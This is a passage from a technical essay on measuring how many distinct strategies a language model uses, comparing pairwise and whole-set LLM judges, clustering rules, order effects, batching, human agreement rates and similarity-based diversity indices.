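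If the judgments are transitive, the procedure finds the one partition that fits them, whatever the order. With a non-transitive triple, the order can matter. Let B be a bridge solution that matches A and C, which differ from each other. If B comes first, both A and C join its cluster, and the strategy count is 1. If A comes first, B joins A's cluster, but C starts a second one because it differs from A. Starting with C also gives two clusters, with B in C's cluster and A alone. A random order therefore gives one strategy with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3.

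The gap can be much wider. If B matches ten solutions that all differ from one another, the count is 1 when B comes first and 10 otherwise. When a bridge connects two large groups, the lower count is unusual. In the earlier example with five solutions that complete the square, four that use the derivative and one that does both, the count is 1 only if the combined solution comes first, which has probability 1/10.

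### The running example in random order

At a threshold of 0.5, the running example is the chain S1–S2–S3–S4–S5. Each solution has a 1/5 chance of coming first.

| First solution | Its cluster | Remaining solutions | Chance of two strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | S1, S2 | S3, S4, S5: one more cluster only if S4 is the earliest of them | 1/3 |
| S2 | S1, S2, S3 | S4, S5: they match | 1 |
| S3 | S2, S3, S4 | S1, S5: they differ | 0 |
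| S4 | S3, S4, S5 | S1, S2: they match | 1 |
| S5 | S4, S5 | S1, S2, S3: one more cluster only if S2 is the earliest of them | 1/3 |

The probability of getting two strategies is (1/3 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1/3)/5 = 8/15, and the probability of getting three is 7/15.

The same cases give the probability of each partition:

| Partition | Strategies | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {S1, S2}, {S3, S4, S5} | 2 | 4/15 |
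| {S1, S2, S3}, {S4, S5} | 2 | 4/15 |
| {S1}, {S2, S3, S4}, {S5} | 3 | 3/15 |
| {S1, S2}, {S3}, {S4, S5} | 3 | 2/15 |
| {S1, S2}, {S3, S4}, {S5} | 3 | 1/15 |
| {S1}, {S2, S3}, {S4, S5} | 3 | 1/15 |

Average linkage, complete linkage and correlation clustering with weights of score − 0.5 all produce the last partition, which greedy clustering produces in only one order out of fifteen. Greedy clustering uses only the yes-or-no answers, so it treats the score of 0.8 between S2 and S3 the same as the 0.6 between S1 and S2.

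### What holds in every order

A solution starts a new cluster only if the judge calls it different from the first member of every existing cluster. The judge therefore calls any two first members different. Every other solution matches at least one first member, the one whose cluster it joined. Any set of solutions with these two properties can be the set of first members, because its members all start clusters if they come first in the order. The smallest and largest such sets give the range of possible cluster counts. In the running example, the possible sets are {S1, S4}, {S2, S4}, {S2, S5} and {S1, S3, S5}.

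The greedy method also produces at least as many clusters as single linkage at the same threshold and at most as many as complete linkage. In the running example, those limits are 1 and 3. The lower limit holds because every solution in a greedy cluster has a "same" link to the cluster's first member, so the whole cluster fits inside one single-linkage cluster. The upper limit holds because the first members are all judged "different" from one another, and complete linkage never puts two "different" solutions together, so it produces at least one cluster for each first member.

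When the solutions are in random order, greedy clustering is the random-pivot algorithm. The first solution is a random pivot, and every solution that matches it joins its cluster. The next cluster starts with the earliest solution that did not match, which is equally likely to be any of the remaining solutions because the original order was random. The same is true of each later cluster. Greedy clustering in random order therefore contradicts, on average, at most three times as many judgments as the partition that contradicts the fewest, but this guarantee doesn't determine the number of clusters.

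Sampling order is usually as good as random order if a model produced the solutions independently under the same conditions. Sorting the solutions before comparing them is riskier. If a researcher puts the longest solutions first, those that combine two ideas will tend to become the first members of clusters and lower the number of clusters.

Judging errors affect greedy clustering differently than they affect the linkage rules. Suppose sixteen solutions share a strategy and the judge wrongly answers "different" for 5% of pairs, independently. Greedy clustering keeps the solutions together only if all 15 comparisons with the first member are correct, which happens about 46% of the time (0.95^15). Single linkage would almost certainly keep them together, and complete linkage would do so about 0.2% of the time. A false "same" in greedy clustering usually misplaces just one solution, and a strategy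 disappears from the count only if no other solution is left to represent it. Under single linkage, the same error can merge two groups of any size.

### How published pipelines group answers

Greedy clustering is best documented for grouping answers by meaning. Results from that work show how the procedure behaves, but they don't measure how accurately it groups math solutions by strategy.

*Semantic Uncertainty* measures how unsure a model is by sampling answers to a question, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. Two answers have the same meaning if a classifier finds that each entails the other, given the question. The algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each group. The paper's justification is that sameness of meaning is transitive. The ten answers sampled per question form 45 pairs, but the average number of distinct meanings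 was between 1.3 and 3.9, so there were few first members to compare with. According to the paper's appendix, the groups might depend on the order of the comparisons.

The classifier agreed with manual labels on about 93% of pairs for one dataset and 95% for the other. At a high sampling temperature, where many answers were nonsensical, its accuracy fell to 61% in a check of 100 classifications. Conflicts would presumably be much more common at that temperature. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that greedy groups matched human groupings on roughly 80% to 89% of pairs, depending on the classifier and question set. Greedy grouping remains in use, for example in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026).

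*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant to count distinct responses to open-ended requests such as "Tell me a riddle". It compares each new response with a random member of each group instead of the first member, and adds it to the first group that matches. The count can therefore vary even when the order is fixed. If the triple with bridge B comes in the order A, B, C, then B joins A, and C is compared with A or B with equal probability. The count is 1 if C is compared with B and 2 if it is compared with A. Averaged over all orders, the probability of a count of 1 is still 1/3.

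Comparing with a random member of each group also removes the guarantee that the groups' first members differ. In the order B, A, C, the algorithm may compare C with A and start a new group for C, although C matches B, the first member of the existing group. The proof of the random-pivot bound therefore doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues' pair classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 held-out pairs, so conflicts between its answers are likely. They report an average of 2.88 distinct responses out of ten for GPT-4o and 6.74 for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Random choices in the grouping are unlikely to explain such a large gap between averages over many prompts, but they could affect the result for a single prompt.

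In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) look for topics on which a model gives unusually uniform answers that other models don't share. They sample six responses per prompt and group them one at a time, using a language model to check entailment in both directions, and never revise an assignment. They argue that processing the responses in sequence is safe because equivalence of meaning is transitive, but the model that checks equivalence may still give non-transitive answers.

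The order of comparison can decide whether a prompt is flagged, because Min and colleagues flag a prompt only if the entropy is at most 0.3. With six responses, the entropy is 0 if all are in one group and at least 0.45 otherwise, so a prompt can be flagged only if all six are in one group. Suppose response A matches the other five, and B, C, D and E match one another but not F. If A comes first, all six form one group and the prompt can be flagged. If B, C, D or E comes first, F is left in a group of its own and the prompt cannot be flagged.

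Their pseudocode also appears to omit a check, described in the text, that stops later groups from taking responses that already belong to a group. Without that check, a response that matches the first members of several groups would end up in the last of those groups instead of the first. This could change which responses are in each group, but not the number of groups, because the same responses would still start groups.

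Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, object to relying on a single member, since one mistaken match is then enough to misplace an answer. They score a new answer against each group by its mean similarity to all members. If there are already m groups, starting a new one has a score of

α/(α + m), with α = 0.5.

The method places each new answer in whichever group, existing or new, has the highest score. Although it borrows from a probabilistic model, its assignments are deterministic once the order and the similarities are fixed. With one existing group, a new answer needs a mean similarity above 0.33 to join it, but with two groups, 0.2 is enough. An early split therefore makes later splits less likely, which is another way the order affects the number of groups.

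In the running example, the rule puts all five solutions in one cluster when they are compared in the order S1 to S5. S4 joins the first three with a mean score of 0.37, and S5 joins the first four with 0.35. In the reverse order, S1 comes last and its mean score with the other four is 0.225, so it starts a second cluster.

Kaur and colleagues also use the higher of the two entailment scores, so that "Paris" matches a longer answer that contains it. For math strategies, this would make bridges more likely, because a solution that combines two ideas contains the solutions that use only one. On question-answering data, their method mostly gave somewhat better uncertainty estimates than the first-member method. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from averaging over members, because they made the other changes at the same time.

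A fixed order makes the result reproducible. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) process answers in decreasing order of their average probability across five fine-tuned versions of a model. Each group's most probable answer represents it, and a new answer joins the group with the strongest match. The most probable answer is a reasonable representative, but another order might still give different groups. In the running example, joining the strongest match would settle whether S3 goes with S2 or S4 when both are first members. It would not change the number of clusters, because the same solutions would start them.

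Manchingal and colleagues report two partitions of the same answers. The finer one requires all five versions to call an answer equivalent to a group's representative. The coarser one links two answers if any version calls them equivalent, then takes the transitive closure. For Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the finer partition had 2.98 meanings per prompt and the coarser one 1.41. On TriviaQA, the figures were 3.80 and 1.01. The partitions differ in both the standard for a match and the clustering rule, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of order.

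The coarser partition also more often grouped answers that matched the reference with answers that didn't. This happened on 62% of CoQA prompts, compared with 30% for the finer partition. These figures overstate wrong merges because simple text matching misses equivalent answers, such as "Five" and "5". The researchers inspected 40 such prompts from a separate set, grouped by the strict standard, and found that 31 were correct groupings that text matching had missed and 7 were real errors.

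Judges also split answers that belong together. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which groups computer programs by whether they do the same thing, measured this by running the programs. In Python, the judge wrongly separated between 10.3% and 17.9% of responses from programs that gave identical output on the tests. According to the paper, such splits make a model look more uncertain than it is. They would also make a count of strategies too high.

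### The order of the two solutions in a prompt

Apart from the order of the list, the order of the two solutions within a prompt can change the judge's answer. This can happen even when there are only two solutions to cluster, where the order of the list matters only if it determines which solution comes first in the prompt.

The wording of the question can cause part of the effect. Li and colleagues ask whether the second response would give the reader substantially new information compared with the first. Suppose the first solution completes the square and also takes the derivative, while the second only completes the square. The second adds nothing new, so a careful judge could answer "same". In the opposite order, the derivative is new, so the judge could just as reasonably answer "different". A question about whether both solutions use the same main idea doesn't depend on order in this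 way.

Few measured rates exist for equivalence questions. Byun and colleagues found 5 changed answers out of 180, or about 3%, but with so few changes, the true rate for their judge and hypotheses could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. There seems to be no published rate for math strategies, and rates for preference questions are a poor substitute because those questions ask which text is better.

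In greedy clustering, the order of the list and the order of the two solutions in each comparison can change together. If the program always puts a cluster's first member in the first slot and the new solution in the second, reversing the list also reverses the slots. To separate the effects, a researcher can keep the list fixed and swap only the slots, then combine the answers from both slot orders for each pair and shuffle the list.

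### What the remedies cost

Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and requires a rule for when the two answers differ. Suppose each call has a 2% chance of a false "same" and a 5% chance of a false "different", and errors are independent. Requiring "same" both times cuts false "same" answers to 0.04% but raises false "different" answers to nearly 10%. Sixteen solutions that share a strategy would then stay in one greedy cluster only about 21% of the time, compared with 46% with one call per pair. Accepting "same" from either call instead gives about 4% false "same" answers and 0.25% false "different" ones. Averaging the two answers records disagreement as a score but, like the other two rules, doesn't make the judgments transitive.

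**Comparing with every member** can require as many calls as there are pairs, and whether it removes the effect of order depends on the rule for joining:

- If one match is enough and the program merges all clusters that a new solution matches, the result is the transitive closure, which doesn't depend on order.
- If one match is enough but the program never merges clusters, the running example can give anything from one to three strategies. The order S1 to S5 gives one, while starting with S1, S3 and S5 gives three.
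- If a solution must match every member, the running example always gives three strategies, but the groups still vary. Without S5, even the count varies: the order S1, S2, S3, S4 gives two clusters, while starting with S2 and S3 gives three.

A researcher who has paid for every pair has little reason to process the solutions in sequence at all.

**Shuffling the solutions and repeating the clustering** gives a distribution of counts instead of a single count. In the running example, the average count would be 2 × 8/15 + 3 × 7/15, or about 2.47. This is useful for comparing models, because random differences due to order largely average out over many problems, but it doesn't show which count is right for one problem.

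Calls to the judge add up faster than one might expect. The table again uses sixteen solutions in two groups of eight and assumes the judge makes no mistakes. Caching means storing each of the judge's answers and reusing it when the same pair comes up again.

| Procedure | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| One greedy pass | 22 |
| One greedy pass, both ways round | 44 |
| Ten shuffled passes with caching | about 100 |
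| All pairs once | 120 |
| Ten shuffled passes without caching | 220 |
| All pairs, both ways round | 240 |

The figure of 100 follows from the probability that a pass compares a given pair. A pass compares two solutions from different groups only when one of them comes first overall, which has probability 1/8, and two from the same group only when one of them comes first in that group, which has probability 1/4. Over ten passes, the expected number of different pairs compared is 64 × (1 − (7/8)¹⁰) + 56 × (1 − (3/4)¹⁰), or about 100. With 20 more calls, the researcher would have a judgment for every pair and could compute the result of any order without further calls.

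A check that needs fewer calls is to compare every solution with all the first members, including those of later clusters. In this example it adds 7 calls to the original 22, and it finds any solution that matches both first members. But it can miss other conflicts. If S1 and S4 are the first members in the running example, every other solution matches exactly one of them, so the check finds nothing, even though other orders give three strategies.

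**Consensus clustering** combines several partitions into one. A common version records how often each pair shares a cluster and then clusters those shares. For greedy clustering of the running example in random order, the shares are as follows:

| | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S1** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| **S2** | | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **S3** | | | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| **S4** | | | | 0.73 |

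At a threshold of 0.5, the four "same" pairs and three non-transitive triples are unchanged, so consensus clustering still needs a rule for resolving conflicts. One option is to choose the partition with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the individual runs. This is correlation clustering with each pair weighted by its share − 0.5. Here it gives {S1, S2}, {S3}, {S4, S5}, which has three strategies, although most runs have two. Average linkage at 0.5 gives the same partition.

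That partition separates S2 from S3, which the judge matched in eight of ten calls, and keeps S1 with S2, which it matched in only six. S1 and S2 share a cluster more often because S1 has no other match, while S2 and S3 each have two. How often two solutions share a cluster therefore depends on their positions in the chain, not on how often the judge matched them. Rerunning the judge for each pass would recover some of that information, but a researcher who already has scores for all pairs can use them directly. Consensus clustering makes more sense when only finished partitions are available, for instance when several people have each sorted the same solutions.

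## Judges that sort all solutions at once or match them to a list

Consensus clustering starts from finished partitions, which a language model can produce directly, without judging pairs. A researcher can show the model all the solutions in one prompt and ask it to sort them into groups, or give it a list of known strategies and ask which one each solution uses.

Neither kind of judge can return a non-transitive triple. Each solution gets exactly one label, either a group number or the name of a strategy, and two solutions count as the same if their labels are equal. If A and B have equal labels, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. This would hold even if the judge assigned labels at random. A language model may put a solution in two groups or leave one out, but a program can check for this and repeat the call.

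A judge that sorts all the solutions at once needs one call for sixteen solutions instead of 120 pairwise calls, and it doesn't require a clustering rule. But the judge still has to put a bridge solution in one group or another.

### Where the conflict goes

Suppose a judge sorts S2, S3 and S4 from the running example ten times (the results are invented). Four runs give {S2, S3}, {S4}, four give {S2}, {S3, S4}, and two put all three together. Each run is a valid partition, but S2 and S3 share a group six times, as do S3 and S4, while S2 and S4 share one only twice. A majority vote on each pair therefore matches S2 with S3 and S3 with S4, but not S2 with S4, which is non-transitive. The conflict now appears as variation between runs, so a researcher who calls the judge once will not see it.

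There is a limit on how strong such a conflict can be. Let p(x, y) be the share of runs that put x and y together. A run can separate A from C only if it separates A from B or B from C, so

p(A, C) ≥ p(A, B) + p(B, C) − 1.

A pairwise judge's scores can violate this inequality. In the running example, S2 and S3 score 0.8 and S3 and S4 score 0.7, so S2 and S4 would have to score at least 0.5. They score 0.3, so no mixture of partitions has these scores as its averages. A judge that sorts whole sets therefore has to treat at least one of the three pairs differently than the pairwise judge did. In the stable bridge described earlier, the scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05, and the last would have to be at least 0.85 to satisfy the inequality.

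Sorting all solutions at once can still resolve some conflicts. A judge that sees S2, S3 and S4 together can compare them in the same respect and at the same level of detail, whereas a pairwise judge may change its standard from one pair to the next. Sorting at once helps less when a solution combines two ideas or when small differences add up along a chain, because no single standard then determines which group the bridge solution belongs to.

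A researcher can look for hidden conflicts by sorting the solutions several times, shuffling them before each run. Pairs that end up in the same group in about half of the runs are doubtful. Without shuffling, the groups could look stable only because the judge always puts a bridge with whichever neighbour comes first in the prompt.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, made early use of a judge that sorts a whole set of solutions at once. They studied models that solve the same problem several times in one long response. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the model QwQ-32B-Preview produced 13 solutions in a single response, and GPT-4o sorted them into seven clusters. One cluster contains three solutions that simply state that 2 + 3 = 5, and another contains two that count objects.

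Chen and colleagues measured how much of such a response adds a new idea by counting the tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) in the first solution of each cluster and dividing by the total. The result was 323 of 901 tokens, or 35.8%.

GPT-4o could easily have drawn some of the cluster boundaries differently. It separated a check by subtraction from a solution that uses simple equations, but grouped conversions to binary and to Roman numerals together. Merging the subtraction and equation solutions would lower the share to 32.6%, and separating the two conversions would raise it. All of these partitions are transitive, and a single run doesn't show how close GPT-4o came to producing a different one.

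### A definition tested on human labels

Lee and colleagues also used a judge that sorts a whole set of solutions at once, and they compared it with human judgments. Their instructions to annotators give an example for each part of their definition. Algebra and geometry count as different tools, defining an auxiliary function and substituting directly count as different set-ups, and coordinate geometry and classical geometry count as different viewpoints.

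To get labelled pairs, the researchers kept only solutions with a correct answer and correct reasoning. They then sorted each problem's solutions by strategy themselves, and used a problem only if one model's solutions supplied two "same" pairs and two "different" pairs. This gave 80 pairs from 20 problems. The annotators, all graduate students, did not see the researchers' labels.

Annotators agreed on 80% of pairs overall, but on 91% in intermediate algebra and only 67% in both geometry and counting and probability. These percentages are consistent with 40 agreements on 44 algebra pairs and 24 on 36 pairs from the other two topics combined, so the samples are small. Still, 67% is low for a question with two possible answers. If half of the pairs are "same", as in the authors' own labels, two people who guess will agree about 50% of the time.

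Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With chance agreement of 50%, kappa would be about 0.8 for the algebra pairs and 0.33 for the others. If people disagree this much on geometry problems, any judge will have trouble matching their labels.

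The labels could in principle also test whether human judgments are transitive, but only if three of a problem's four pairs joined the same three solutions, which the selection rule of Lee and colleagues does not require. Four pairs can contain at most one such triple, so the 20 problems would supply at most 20. Because each problem has two "same" and two "different" pairs, each triple would have to consist of two solutions that share a strategy and a third that does not. A study designed to test transitivity could get many more triples from the same number of pairs. Eight sets of five solutions also have 80 pairs, but they contain 80 complete triples of all kinds.

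The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, with a standard error of about four percentage points because the sample is small. Lee and colleagues had developed its prompt on separate examples. The comparison covers only judgments of pairs, so it doesn't measure whether the judge reports the right number of strategies.

### Instructions to merge when in doubt

In early trials, simple prompts made the judge split too much. It separated solutions that used the same idea because they differed in notation, formatting, an extra check at the end, or an equivalent way of writing an equation. Lee and colleagues responded with a prompt that favours merging:

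1. It lists differences that do not count, including variable names, the order of steps, the level of detail and algebraic tidying.
2. It asks the judge to merge solutions when a difference is ambiguous or mostly a matter of presentation.
3. It suggests that solutions usually belong together if one sentence can explain why both work.
4. It asks the judge to compare every pair of groups before finishing, and to merge groups that differ only in execution.

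This instruction settles many close cases in advance, but chains can still be a problem. Suppose the judge first sorts the running example into {S1, S2}, {S3} and {S4, S5}. The reasons for separating S2 from S3 are weak, so the judge merges the first two groups. The reasons for separating S3 from S4 are also weak, so it merges again and reports one strategy, even though S1 and S5 have almost nothing in common. If merging depends on the closest members of two groups, the instruction works like single linkage.

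Lee and colleagues used another GPT-5.2 judge to select problems with several possible approaches. GPT-5.2 wrote four plans for each problem, and a smaller model tried to carry them out. The judge then counted the distinct approaches among the plans that led to at least one correct solution, and Lee and colleagues kept problems with at least three. This judge used the same three-part definition, but with instructions not to merge plans merely because they came from the same area of mathematics.

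Under this second prompt, the judge must also report one approach for simple problems where one standard method dominates, whatever the plans look like. The prompt's examples include solving a single quadratic equation and applying a discriminant condition. The running example, finding the minimum of x² − 6x + 11, would probably fall under this rule, so its strategy count would be 1 regardless of how its five solutions compare. Even with the same definition of "different", the count can depend on the prompt's instructions for close or simple cases.

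The published clustering example includes a similar close case. The problem gives a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15 and asks for the length of the angle bisector from C. All six solutions first find where the bisector meets the opposite side. Four then quote a formula for its length, one applies Stewart's theorem (a general formula for the length of a line from a corner of a triangle to the opposite side), and one uses the law of cosines. The bisector formula is a special case of Stewart's theorem combined with the first step, so those four solutions relate to the Stewart solution much as S3 does to S2. A judge could reasonably count either two or three strategies.

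### Batches and representatives

Lee and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem to estimate coverage, and their judge did not sort all the correct ones in a single prompt. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the correct solutions into batches of at most eight.
2. Have the judge sort each batch separately.
3. Pick one representative from every cluster.
4. Have the judge sort all the representatives in one final pass.
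5. Put each solution in the final cluster of its representative.

If all 64 solutions are correct, this takes nine calls. Sorting one model's solutions to 150 problems cost about $7. But most pairs of solutions never appear in the same prompt. If the judge finds two clusters in each batch, the batches contain 224 pairs and the final pass adds 112 new ones, which makes 336 of the 2,016 pairs. Whether two solutions in any other pair end up in the same cluster depends on how the judge grouped their representatives.

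The final pass can merge clusters but not split them, so if the judge wrongly puts a rare strategy in a larger cluster within a batch, later steps cannot separate it again. False splits between batches are easier to repair because the judge sees representatives of both clusters again. The procedure therefore favors merging, as does the prompt.

The running example shows how the choice of representatives affects the outcome. Its five solutions would fit in one batch of eight, so we use a batch size of three. We also assume that the judge always returns the partition with the highest total weight for the solutions it is given, using the correlation clustering weights of score − 0.5. Given all five solutions at once, it returns {S1}, {S2, S3}, {S4, S5}.

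In the order S1 to S5, the first batch gives {S1} and {S2, S3}, and the second gives {S4, S5}. There are four ways to choose the representatives:

| Representatives | Merged in the final pass | Final partition | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2, S4 | S1 and S2 | {S1, S2, S3}, {S4, S5} | 2 |
| S1, S2, S5 | S1 and S2 | {S1, S2, S3}, {S4, S5} | 2 |
| S1, S3, S4 | S3 and S4 | {S1}, {S2, S3, S4, S5} | 2 |
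| S1, S3, S5 | none | {S1}, {S2, S3}, {S4, S5} | 3 |

Only the last choice gives the same result as sorting all five solutions at once. A different order can reduce the number of strategies to one. If the solutions arrive in the order S3, S4, S5, S1, S2, the first batch becomes the cluster {S3, S4, S5} and the second becomes {S1, S2}. With S3 and S2 as representatives, the final pass merges the two clusters because S3 and S2 score 0.8. Any other pair of representatives leaves two strategies.

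The judge in this illustration always gives the same judgment on a given pair, so all the variation comes from batching. A real judge would add more variation, partly because its judgment of two solutions may depend on what else is in the prompt. Repeating the whole procedure with new batches and representatives would reveal unstable counts. For 64 solutions, ten such runs take 90 calls, compared with 2,016 for one call per pair.

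### The same models under a second judge

To see how much their results depended on GPT-5.2, Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 also agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs, but it made mistakes on different pairs. On the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed with each other, GPT-5.2 was right about 62 and Claude Sonnet 5 about 57. If 85% means 68 of 80 pairs for both, Claude Sonnet 5 matched about five more labels than GPT-5.2 on the 16 disputed pairs, where the human labels are least reliable.

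Both judges then sorted correct solutions from five versions of Qwen2.5-3B: the base model, one trained with GRPO for correct answers only, and three trained with methods that also reward variety. DQO measures variety by embeddings, DIVER-TD by wording and DIVER-ED by equations. The table gives the average number of clusters expected among 16 correct solutions. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs with different random seeds. The judge for that column was apparently GPT-5.2, since the base model's value there matches its value under GPT-5.2.

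| Model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.302 | 2.129 | no training |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.791 | 1.707 ± 0.091 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.766 | 1.690 ± 0.141 |
| DIVER-TD | 1.519 | 1.756 | 1.613 ± 0.088 |
| DIVER-ED | 1.884 | 1.712 | 1.753 ± 0.124 |

The base model has the most clusters under both judges, leading by 0.42 under GPT-5.2 and 0.34 under Claude Sonnet 5. Across the repeated training runs, its count is more than four standard deviations above every trained version's average. The finding that training narrows the range of strategies therefore holds under either judge.

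The order of the trained models does depend on the judge. Of the four, DIVER-ED ranks highest under GPT-5.2, where it leads GRPO by 0.10, and lowest under Claude Sonnet 5, where it trails GRPO by 0.08. The difference between two single training runs has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so neither gap is good evidence that one method preserves more strategies than the other. Lee and colleagues likewise conclude that none of the variety rewards preserves coverage significantly better than GRPO.

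Variation between training seeds can't explain why the two judges give different numbers for the same trained model. For DIVER-TD the judges differ by 0.24, more than twice the standard deviation between its training runs. The four trained models differ by up to 0.37 clusters under GPT-5.2, but by up to 0.08 under Claude Sonnet 5. Part of this could be chance in how each judge sorted the solutions. Having each judge sort the same solutions repeatedly would measure how much. Evidently, two judges with equal agreement on human-labelled pairs can still disagree about how many strategies a model uses.

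### Matching solutions to known strategies

*Beyond Accuracy* instead fixes the strategies before any judge sees a model's solution. It takes human solutions to 80 AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME problems, all from American competitions, from the Art of Problem Solving website. It then groups the solutions to each problem by the decisive step in the reasoning, which gives 217 strategy families, an average of 2.7 per problem.

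Building the list required human judgments of sameness. Two pairs of coders independently worked through 30 problems in total, 14 for one pair and 16 for the other, and reached 93.3% agreement, with a kappa of 0.865. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because the coders often used different names for strategies and the researchers matched up the names before measuring agreement. Matching the names already meant deciding, in part, which strategies were the same.

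Four models then solved each problem in as many ways as they could. Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-flash, assigned each of the 924 resulting solutions to one reference family or labelled it "novel" or "uncertain". They chose the same label for 85.4% of the solutions (kappa = 0.805). Human coders settled the 184 cases where the AI coders disagreed about the label, the validity of the reasoning or the correctness of the result.

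The AI coders can agree on a wrong label. Human coders checked 261 strategy labels on which both AI coders had agreed and chose the same label for 84.7% of them. If this sample is typical, a person would change about one in seven of the labels that nobody reviewed.

The list also records decisions about close cases. One problem is to count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, with one cube left over. The first reference strategy matches each tower with an arrangement of all nine cubes in which the left-over cube comes last, which gives 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260. The second counts the towers separately for each colour of left-over cube and adds 280 + 420 + 560.

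GPT-5.4 produced a third calculation, which started with all 3⁸ colourings of eight cubes and subtracted those that use too many of one colour, correcting for overlaps. The solution was placed in the second family because a note in the list includes case-based complementary counting there, though a pairwise judge might well call it a new strategy. Every coder who follows the note will make the same decision, whether or not it is a good one.

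Some solutions fit the list less neatly. Each still gets exactly one label, even if that label doesn't describe it. For a problem about two overlapping triangles in a regular hexagon, the list has one family for cutting the region into simple shapes, one for dividing it by symmetry, and one for transforming the figure. One GPT-5.4 solution cut the overlap into a central triangle and three congruent side triangles, which seems to fit the first two families. Both AI coders and the final coding put it in the transformation family, although the solution does not transform the figure.

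### Strategies missing from the list

Solutions that match no reference family get the label "novel", and the valid ones become new families. The coders must decide without the list whether two novel solutions share a strategy, and those decisions can conflict.

The number of distinct novel strategies depends heavily on this step. Subtracting recovered reference strategies from each model's total leaves 34 novel strategies for Gemini, 24 for DeepSeek, 21 for GPT and 10 for Claude, or 89 in all. *Beyond Accuracy* reports 50 distinct ones, because several models found some of the same strategies. With these per-model counts, the distinct total could have been anywhere from 34, if the other models' novel strategies had all matched Gemini's, to 89, if no strategies had matched across models. Combinatorics and probability account for 36 of the 50, so counts in those areas depend most on how the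 coders grouped novel solutions.

In a few cases, the researchers also divided or merged reference families in the list because of model solutions. This probably improved the list, but it made the strategies available to the coders depend slightly on which models took part.

On 20 of the problems, DeepSeek recovered 28 of the 55 reference strategies after one run and 36 after two. Each run used new solutions, so these figures don't measure whether the coders would give the same solution the same label twice.

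### What each design fixes in advance

| Design | Fixed before judging | Left to the judge | Treatment of a bridge solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge with a clustering rule | Rule and threshold | Each pair | The conflict is visible, and the rule overrules an answer |
| GPT-4o in Chen and colleagues | The solutions to compare | Number and content of the clusters | One cluster, with no sign of a conflict |
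| GPT-5.2 in Lee and colleagues | Definition, preference for merging, batch size | Number and content of the clusters | One cluster, which may change with the batch or representative |
| AI coders in *Beyond Accuracy* | Strategy families for each problem | Which family each solution uses | One family, or "uncertain" if several fit |

Matching solutions to a list makes models easier to compare, because a solution's label depends on the solution and the list, not on the other solutions in the sample. When a judge sorts a whole set at once, adding one solution can change how it groups the others, so "cluster 2" may mean different things for two models even on the same problem.

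But the people who write the list decide how finely to divide strategies. Suppose a list for the running example contains the discriminant, completing the square, the derivative and direct comparison of f(u) with f(v). S3, which uses the vertex formula, then has to be grouped with S2 or S4, and the strategy count is 4. If the list has a separate entry for the vertex formula, the count is 5. If it has one entry for algebra and one for reasoning about where the function rises and falls, the count is 2. These groupings are all transitive, but none matches the count of 3 that correlation clustering found at a cut-off of 0.5.

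Both designs could keep their simple counts and still identify bridge solutions if the judge gave each solution a main label and also named any other group or family it would fit. For S3, the judge might choose completing the square and add the derivative as an alternative. *Beyond Accuracy* comes close to this by allowing "uncertain" when a solution overlaps several families, and by asking its AI coders how confident they are in each match. A list of alternatives would be more informative, because a researcher could recompute the strategy count with each bridge solution moved to its second choice.

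## Diversity measures that need no clusters

Recording a second choice for each bridge solution shows how much a strategy count could change, but still produces a count of groups. A researcher who only wants to know how varied a model's solutions are can compute a single number from the pair scores without grouping the solutions. This avoids rounding scores to "same" or "different", so the researcher doesn't have to override any of the judge's answers.

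### One divided by the mean score

Ecologists face a similar problem when they measure biodiversity. A plain species count rates six kinds of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, a 2012 paper, propose a family of measures that also use the similarity between species. One of them is the reciprocal of the mean similarity of two randomly chosen individuals. For n solutions with similarity scores s(i, j), it is

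D = n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j).

The sum covers all ordered pairs, including each solution paired with itself, which has a score of 1. In the running example, the five self-pairs contribute 5. The ten scores in the table add up to 4.1 and count twice, once in each order. The total is 13.2, so D = 25/13.2, or about 1.89.

D is an effective number, so if the solutions form k equally large groups, with scores of 1 within groups and 0 between them, then D = k. A value of 1.89 means slightly less variety than two equally common, completely different strategies. Leinster and Cobbold point out that the formula doesn't require a definition of a species. They recommend it for microbes, where biologists can measure similarity well but have trouble drawing boundaries between species.

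D has no threshold, so small changes in the scores change it only slightly. Two more "same" calls for S3 and S5 are enough to change the result of correlation clustering, but they lower D only from 1.89 to 1.84. Judge errors also affect D less than they affect single linkage. In the earlier case of sixteen solutions in two groups of eight, 2% false "same" and 5% false "different" answers typically move D from 2 to about 2.05, whereas single linkage usually joins the two groups.

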